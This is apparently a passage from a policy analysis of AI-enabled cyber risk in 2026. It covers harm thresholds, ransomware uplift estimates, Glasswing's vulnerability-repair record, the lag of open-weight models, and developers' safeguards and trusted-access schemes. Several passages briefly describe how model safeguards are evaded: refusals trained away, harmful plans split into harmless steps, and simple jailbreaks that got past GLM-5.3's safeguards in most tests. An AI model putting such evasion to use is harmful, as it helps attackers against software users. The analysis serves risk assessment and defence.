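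Google's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without specifying how much harm that is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. Most of the developers' thresholds they list contain no number. An exception is the AI company Magic's "Critical" level, which includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. That would be easier to test than "meaningful" help, but it doesn't specify how much harm would follow.

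A limit on added expected harm would address this directly. Before testing a model, a developer or government would choose the scenarios to count and the most harm it would accept. It would allow a release only if

(harm with the model − harm without it) × share that safeguards fail to prevent ≤ limit

Suppose the limit for the ransomware scenario is $100 million of added harm a year, a figure invented for illustration. The October 2025 models add $156 million compared with no AI, so their safeguards would have to prevent at least 36% of that harm. Outsiders could then debate whether the safeguards do so, which is a much clearer question than whether the uplift is "meaningful".

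The developer would also have to say beforehand how sure it needs to be that harm will stay within its limit. If it accepted up to $500 million of total harm in this scenario, the simulation's most likely result would be well within the limit, but the top of the 90% range would be more than three times the limit. The decision would therefore depend on which of these two values the developer's rule used.

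Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the idea to cybercrime as a whole. They start from an estimate that it causes $500 billion of harm a year without AI. With their own illustrative figures for attackers, success rates and damage, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure that California and New York use in their legal definitions of catastrophic risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to

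1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of what they would have through a public service. By this calculation, keeping the model inside the company would be acceptable, and giving it to vetted users might be if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough.

However, the $1 billion legal limit is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so a chatbot that made phishing very slightly more profitable could exceed it without being able to exploit any software vulnerabilities. About 73% of the $67.9 billion estimate comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that the legal limit refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The conclusion could change with a different limit, since $67.9 billion would fall short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe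 harm.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget. To guard against flukes, they want the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they name, a single success always meets that condition, however many attempts fail. Their rule is in effect a capability threshold. They use their dollar estimate of harm to argue for having a threshold, but the rule doesn't depend on it.

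### How one wrong input changes the answer

When an estimate of harm is the product of several quantities, an error in one changes the result by the same factor. Such an error could easily arise in the number of attempts in the ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues found no usable data on failed attacks, so they estimated the number in three indirect ways. An estimate of how much work a gang can handle gave 150 attempts a year, past successes implied 350, and the assumption that a gang needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated gave 400. They settled on 200 and warned that the workload estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

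The next table shows the effect of such an error, using the October 2025 models and the same invented limit of $100 million.

| Actual number of attempts | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Added harm | Share that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | $102 million | $258 million | $156 million | 36% |
| A third as many, with or without AI | $34 million | $86 million | $52 million | None |
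| Three times as many, with or without AI | $307 million | $775 million | $468 million | 79% |
| Three times as many, but only with AI | $102 million | $775 million | $673 million | 85% |

The same model could pass without any safeguards or need very good ones. In the second and third rows, AI still multiplies the harm by 2.5, because the error changes the harm with and without AI by the same factor. A ratio is therefore more reliable than a dollar figure when AI doesn't change the uncertain quantity. The last row is more worrying because the error is in how attackers would respond to AI, which the calculation is supposed to predict. If a second input were also too low by a factor of three, the harm with AI would be nine times the original estimate.

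Anterola and colleagues make a similar check by varying the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the added harm from public access between about $14 billion and $136 billion. This whole range is above their $1 billion reference, so they are confident that public access exceeds it. But the range covers only their uncertainty about existing crime. They also had to guess how much AI would increase that crime, in proportional terms, and at the low end of the range a guess fourteen times too high would reverse the result.

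### Few experts, old tests and rare disasters

Nine people are a small group for estimating global harm. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The simulated experts agreed with one another more, but they all came from the same model, so they may have shared its mistakes. They concluded that the AI of 2025 would reduce the harm from elite spies and from ransomware against large companies, partly because it might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that some of this reduction came from the way the simulated experts set their ranges.

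The benchmarks also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 had solved 94% of Cybench by July 2026. Once several models can solve the hardest tasks, the risk models produce the same estimate for all of them, even if only one can write browser exploits. The experts' "current" column refers to leading models that scored 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so a reader who applies it to models in late 2026 will underestimate them.

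Newer calculations can rely on outdated numbers. Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench because models have nearly solved it, but they recommend CyberGym as a test on which models still have room to improve, citing a top score of about 20% from 2025. But their own comparison of tests includes a score of 81.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on part of CyberGym. They also use the 2025 ransomware probabilities to illustrate an attack that takes over a whole network, although the hardest steps in that kind of attack are probably different. They leave those probabilities out of their $67.9 billion total, but someone who reused the illustration might include them in an estimate of harm.

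Average harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. Suppose one model leads to 1,000 more ransomware attacks a year, each costing $100,000. Another leads to no extra ransomware but creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion attack on power grids. Both add an average of $100 million in harm a year, so both would pass or fail the same limit on expected harm. Murray and colleagues accept that experts are bad at judging such rare events, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of harm above a certain amount.

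*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions measures that could help, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in, for example, the worst 1% of cases. A government could set one limit for average harm and another for harm in the worst cases. But someone would still have to estimate how likely the worst cases are, with even less data than we have on ordinary ransomware.

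### The guesses behind every release decision

The best reply to these objections is that developers make such guesses even when they don't state them. If a company releases a model because its safeguards are "sufficient", it has assumed something about how many attackers will get past them, what those attackers will do with the model and how much damage is acceptable. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts see where they disagree. For instance, a sceptic could accept every figure in the ransomware table except the number of attempts, and the other experts could then look for evidence on that figure.

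This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but a weaker one for letting the result determine whether a model is released. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". A company under pressure to release could choose inputs that keep the total just below the limit, and the result would look more scientific than a plain statement of its opinion. Setting the limit before testing prevents the company from moving it afterwards, but not from choosing inputs to fit it. Outsiders would also have to approve the inputs in advance, or at least be able to change them and see whether the decision changes.

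For now, the calculations are most useful for showing which missing evidence matters most. In the ransomware scenario, a better exploit benchmark would help less than knowing how many more companies a gang attacks once it has a capable model, and how often safeguards stop it. Developers could learn part of this from their own records of blocked accounts and attempted misuse.

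## Whether defenders gain enough before attackers catch up

The harm a model leads to also depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers have a model that can find them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could start repairing early. Whether that helps depends on how fast the partners can fix the flaws it finds and how long it takes attackers to get an equally capable model.

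### The case for wide access

Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need AI agents that can attack. They expect AI to end the protection most organisations have had from the shortage of expert attackers. An AI agent can cheaply tailor an attack to each target, so its owner can profit even if almost every attack fails. The organisations newly at risk use old devices, niche web services and poorly maintained programs that nobody used to bother attacking. Few of them would be among a developer's selected partners.

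Zhuo and colleagues don't expect restrictions to keep attackers from getting AI agents that can exploit vulnerabilities. A model trained without exploits can still reason about code, and attackers can train away its refusals. Filters on a model's answers can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps. Limits on who may use a model don't stop people from running an open-weight one. If attackers will get these agents anyway, withholding them from defenders only leaves defenders less prepared.

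However, Zhuo and colleagues would confine the strongest agents to audited cyber ranges and use what those agents discover to produce patches, tests and purely defensive agents for general release. Their paper is therefore a better argument for sharing defensive tools widely than for releasing a model that writes exploits. It is unclear how far anyone can separate defensive tools from offensive ones, because explaining the cause of a flaw is part of an attacker's work.

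The number of defenders who need these tools is a stronger argument for wide access. Anthropic began with about 50 partners and added about 150 on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. Anthropic chose new partners whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration access, but it favours large organisations. If a smaller company writes its own software for 3,000 customers, the partners' scans of other code won't find the flaws in it.

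Some critics also doubt the danger that restriction is meant to prevent. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which attackers had exploited. GLM-5.3 is a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. More than a month after its release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw no serious attack publicly attributed to it and thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

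We can conclude little from either observation. If maintainers had succeeded in repairing the other flaws in time, we would also see only two of the 442 exploited. Investigators usually can't tell which model wrote an exploit, and a month is short compared with the median of 80 days that VulnCheck found between a flaw's publication and its exploitation.

### The case for a head start

Supporters of a head start reply that most people can benefit from the model without having access to it. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer. A few hundred well-chosen organisations can therefore protect billions of people, while each additional user of an unrestricted model increases the chance that it reaches an attacker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the partner programme of that name, added that no developer yet had safeguards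 strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview led it to repair 271 flaws in Firefox 150. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the older model discovered 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The fixes are more important than the discoveries, since users are no safer until a flaw is fixed.

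Other organisations that control their own code have also repaired it quickly. Customers used Anthropic's scanning tool, which runs on its public models, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. By November Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of these issues may have been minor, so the number can't be compared directly with Mozilla's.

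These results support both sides. They show that a head start can work, but also that repairs go fastest when the people with the model own the code, which is a reason to give more code owners access to the model.

### Glasswing's record in open-source software

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, with a ledger showing the status of individual findings. The table's May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from Anthropic's progress report. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

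| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers (dashboard) | Patched (dashboard) | Reported but not marked fixed (ledger) | Marked fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | – | – |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | – | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,866 | 217 |

The last two columns for November have attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Only 15 more flaws had been marked "fixed" since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws.

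But the count of 217 repairs is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's figures with the dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, only 217 of which were marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the same report.

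Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most maintainers were still within the 90 days it gave them before publishing a flaw. By November, that period had passed for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, 967 would have remained unpatched, though Anthropic may have withdrawn some of these or found them to be duplicates.

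It is also uncertain how many of the reported flaws are real. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed (94.2%), but they had reviewed only about a sixth of everything the models found. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A low repair rate is less worrying if many of the unrepaired reports were wrong or unimportant.

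### Why finding outruns fixing

A model can scan a thousand projects at once, but people still have to check what it finds. For each reviewed finding, a security firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough.

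In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That sounds quick, but it presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which tend to be the easy or urgent ones. The number of open reports gives another way to check. Between 22 May and 2 November, about 5.4 months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month. If each took two weeks, or 0.46 months, the number open at any time would be about

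650 × 0.46 ≈ 300

By November the dashboard had about 4,460 reports without a patch, 15 times as many. Some were minor or mistaken, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Giving maintainers the tools doesn't remove this work. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans a project at its maintainers' request and sends them findings that no person has checked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, published 34 of the reports curl had received. He had rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and he hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Curl is one unusually well-examined project, so the results may be better elsewhere. But every false report takes time that maintainers could have spent on a real flaw. Cornelißen reports that curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only as public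 issues, because of an "avalanche" of them.

Wide access would therefore most help organisations that have both their own code and the staff to repair it. A volunteer who already has a long list of unread reports needs another programmer more than another scanner. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts responded to Anthropic's wider access programme in October by naming repair as the real bottleneck.

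### When secrecy stops protecting anyone

Flaws have usually stayed private while maintainers worked on them, on the assumption that nobody else would find the same ones soon. That assumption is getting weaker. Garrity had warned that the longer a flaw waits, the more likely someone else is to find it. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November, though some may only be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice. VulnCheck had already described an outside case in June, when it reported that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

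Anthropic has also seen rediscovery increase. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortened the period before the company makes a flaw public. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. Anthropic gave maintainers with overdue serious flaws another 30 days before it publishes them.

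Suppose that someone else has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day. The chance that they find it within 90 days is

1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60%

and within 30 days it is about 26%. A shorter deadline is clearly better if it gets the maintainer to finish sooner. If the maintainer can't finish in 30 days, though, Anthropic's publication tells every attacker about a flaw that still has no fix. The company says it will suggest patches where possible, agree on a manageable pace with maintainers and allow more time for software that is hard to update. The large number of unpatched reports suggests that many projects will need these exceptions.

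A fix can also put people at risk, because attackers can learn about the flaw from it. In open-source projects, they may be able to do this before the patched program is released. Suppose the maintainers of the file-transfer server add the missing check to their public source code on Monday but don't release an update for the version most customers use until three weeks later. Anyone following the code can see the change, work out what it prevents and attack customers who have no update to install yet.

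Roi Nisimi searches for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. A defender can use a list of them to demand the missing updates, and an attacker can use it to choose targets. Maintainers who write patches faster will therefore reduce the danger only if they also release them promptly and users install them.

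### How far open models trail

Defenders have the most time if attackers must wait for an open-weight model as good as the restricted one. AISI tried to measure that wait in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested each open model, found the closed models that did about as well and counted the months between their releases.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, some suited to technical people without security experience and others hard enough to need an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a gap of four months. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was five months.

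The gap was larger on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few simulations of this kind, and because a model that stops partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Combining both kinds of test, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

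The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. If a successful attack brought in $10,000, the attacker would break even with

$1,200 ÷ $10,000 = 12%

of attempts succeeding when paying the expert, but with only 0.46% succeeding at GLM-5.2's price. GLM-5.2 didn't complete this attack, so the saving is not yet real. But once a model at that price can complete such attacks even occasionally, Zhuo and colleagues' fear about neglected targets becomes much more plausible.

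AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them. It also warns that the result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest improvements AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the best models from February, before those improvements.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that developed Kimi K3, made the model available through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

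| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Browser flaws for which the model ran its own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leaders, especially at finishing exploits. But it completed one attack in ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The test network had no active defenders, and ten attempts are so few that the true success rate could be below 1% or as high as about 45%.

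The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The US models took the same tests with their safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what an ordinary user could get from each one.

Moonshot went ahead and released the weights, TechInformed reports. Its licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but this is unlikely to stop a criminal from using the model privately. Irregular ran its own copy of the model for the tests described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but it failed to break into any of the real products in FrontierCyber.

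Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it judged the model good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had a model with strong exploit-writing abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor with an interest in emphasising the dangers of open models,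 but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

How far GLM-5.3 lags behind the leading models depends on what researchers measure, because it isn't equally strong at everything. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The table adds results from CAISI (2026) and from Epoch AI, a research group whose results Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

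| Who measured | Open model | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall cyber ability | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits, compared with Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | An index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |

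Barry's figure is a reason not to assume the lag will keep shrinking. But for a defender worried about new exploits, the five months since Mythos Preview matter more than the index. That gap was also surprisingly short. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but one company released a similar model to everyone about three months later. Partners who joined in June had only those three months to prepare.

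### Repairs against a five-month lag

The open-source record allows a rough estimate of what defenders can do in five months. On 22 May maintainers had about 1,500 reports without a patch. Between then and November they patched

(629 − 97) ÷ 5.4 ≈ 99

flaws a month, which is close enough to 100. Users also need time to install each patch, for which the example uses Verizon's median of 43 days, or 1.4 months. The number of repairs in place before attackers catch up is then

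repairs per month × (lag in months − 1.4)

and with a five-month lag it is 100 × 3.6 = 360, or 24% of the 1,500. The next table varies both the lag and the repair rate, and assumes that no new reports arrive.

| Lag | In place at 100 repairs a month | In place at 300 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17% | 52% |
| 5 months | 24% | 72% |
| 7 months | 37% | All |
| 10 months | 57% | All |

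With a five-month lag, tripling the repair rate would help more than doubling the lag, which supports spending money on maintainers as well as on keeping models away from attackers. In reality, new reports kept arriving, more than six times as fast as patches, so the share of reports without a patch fell only from about 94% in May to 88% in November. In early September, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not fixed.

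The order of repairs matters as well. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, and had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. If maintainers had known about all of these and worked on nothing else, 360 repairs would have covered 28% of the 1,282 serious flaws still open. A few of those flaws probably matter far more than the rest, so fixing them first could prevent more than 28% of the harm.

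The example applies only to reports that outsiders send to open-source projects. Mozilla, which made 271 fixes in one release, would have very different figures in the same table. Five months can be enough time for an organisation with the model, the code and the staff to fix its flaws, but it was far too short to fix most of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list.

### Why open weights need stronger evidence

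AISI describes the risk of misuse from releasing a model's weights as persistent and irreversible, because the developer can't take them back. A developer can correct a mistake about a hosted model once someone notices it, but attackers can keep using an open model until it is no longer useful to them.

Suppose that a model, if it turns out to be dangerous, leads to $10 million of extra harm a month. A developer that hosts it notices after two months and shuts it off, so the harm is $20 million. With open weights, attackers use it for a year until something better replaces it, and the harm is $120 million. If releasing the model either way brings $12 million in benefits, hosting it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it is dangerous is below

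12 ÷ 20 = 60%

but releasing the weights is worthwhile only below

12 ÷ 120 = 10%

The figures are invented, but they show why test results that justify hosting a model may not justify giving away its weights.

Supporters of open weights can object that the benefits last longer too. Defenders can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own systems and keep it, whereas everyone who used Fable 5 lost it for 19 days in June. Z.ai itself used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If the benefits of open weights were also six times as large, the two limits in the example would be the same. But the repair figures suggest that many defenders can't use an open model as quickly as attackers can, at least in its first months.

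Testers also have to anticipate what people will do with the weights later. Users can specialise the model in hacking and connect it to better tools, so testing it only as released can miss much of the risk. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared one week after the model did and relied mainly on one exploit benchmark and one cyber range. It was a useful warning but weak evidence for judging an irreversible release.

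Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 gave selected security partners time to test the model. It gave open-source maintainers much less time to act on what the partners learned. At 100 repairs a month, maintainers would have patched only about 50 flaws in two weeks. A developer could get better evidence by hosting a model for several months before releasing its weights. The developer would see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still stop them, and defenders could use that time to fix flaws.

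## What developers have done with the results

Anthropic and OpenAI host their best models themselves, so they can give some users more of a model's abilities than others and change the terms later. The table compares their main decisions in 2026 about models that can write exploits.

| Decision | What the tests showed | What the developer did | What it cost users | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
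| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Working exploits for major browsers and operating systems | Gave it to vetted partners only | Everyone else went without it, even for harmless work | A similar model reached the public two months later |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Similar ability, and no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty | Released one model in two forms, with and without cyber safeguards | A weaker model answered in less than 5% of sessions, on average | The US government's directive took both offline for part of June |
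| OpenAI's trusted access, from February | Models at or near the High level | Released them to everyone, with looser safeguards for vetted users | Safeguards blocked some defensive work | OpenAI added more levels of access and specialised models |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical ability, and 91.5% of hostile test requests refused | Released it to everyone, but reserved exploit work for vetted users | Most defenders couldn't use it to write exploits | A specialised version followed in November |
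| Anthropic's pause, announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers not good enough for more capable models | Postponed some launches | Customers had to wait for new models | Too early to tell |

### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview mainly because of its capabilities. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the company's comparison of two models on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway in another 29.

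Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and $100 million in usage credits to partners such as Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Nobody else could use the model, even for harmless tasks, and Anthropic didn't plan to ever release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It wanted first to develop safeguards that would block the most dangerous outputs, then try them on a new Opus model that posed less risk.

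Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. In the launch announcement, it describes Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Based on capability alone, Fable 5 would have stayed with the partners too, but Anthropic now considered its safeguards strong enough. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, another high exploit score adds little to the decision, and release depends on whether the safeguards work.

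Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is reasonable for a company that hosts its models, but much less convincing for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

When Fable 5's classifiers pass a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers cover more than exploits because Fable 5 is also good at other parts of an attack, such as studying a target and moving between machines. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around them.

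The classifiers intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for security professionals. If 3% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%.

Business customers also gave up some privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic sent through other companies' services. It wanted the records to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

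Partners who already had Mythos Preview could switch to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, at less than half the price. Anthropic planned to let other security organisations apply later. Three days after the launch, the export-control directive interrupted these plans. Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter classifier.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI mostly released its new models to everyone and varied what each user could do with them. In February 2026, it introduced safeguards for models with High cyber capability with GPT-5.3 Codex, a model built for programming. In March it extended them to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with such protections, according to the news summary *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

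In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme for defenders, with three versions of GPT-5.5. The ordinary version had the standard safeguards. A second version, with looser safeguards, was available to verified defenders through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialists who attack systems with the owners' permission.

OpenAI later divided the programme into two levels. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on its general models. OpenAI said it offered this level because the standard safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol could block legitimate defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber at the Red level, a model trained to be better at tasks such as finding zero-days and chaining exploits, and to refuse fewer risky requests.

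Trusted access is a sensible response to dual use because a maintainer and an attacker may both ask a model, in the same words, to prove that the flaw in the file-transfer server is exploitable. A classifier that reads only the request can't tell them apart, so the developer has to know something about who sent it.

The vetting then has to admit defenders and keep out attackers. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, 20 of them attackers, and the developer's checks admit 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers. The developer admits 931 defenders and one attacker, and turns away 49 defenders. Stricter checks might keep out that attacker but would probably also turn away more defenders. The example leaves out attackers who take over an approved user's account. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and individual members must turn on extra account security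 before they can use Daybreak Blue.

### A Critical model for everyone

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. The Preparedness Framework permits release at that level if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and then concluded that they met this standard.

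Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have Astra review code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and vetted users were to get them later through Daybreak Blue. The difference between the two levels of access was large. The table shows how often Astra completed three kinds of security task in OpenAI's tests.

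| Task | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Below 100% | 100% |
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking systems to test their defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue users were therefore about 38 times as likely to get a working proof of concept. Their access was still limited, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in another test that covers a wider range of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also keeps monitoring vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

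Because of these safeguards, a maintainer without Daybreak Blue can use Astra to look for flaws but can rarely get it to prove which ones are exploitable. That proof can be important, as with the FreeBSD flaw that looked harmless until Mythos Preview tried to exploit it. OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt work that doesn't seem related to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the interrupted task and let it continue, but when a program uses Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task just stops.

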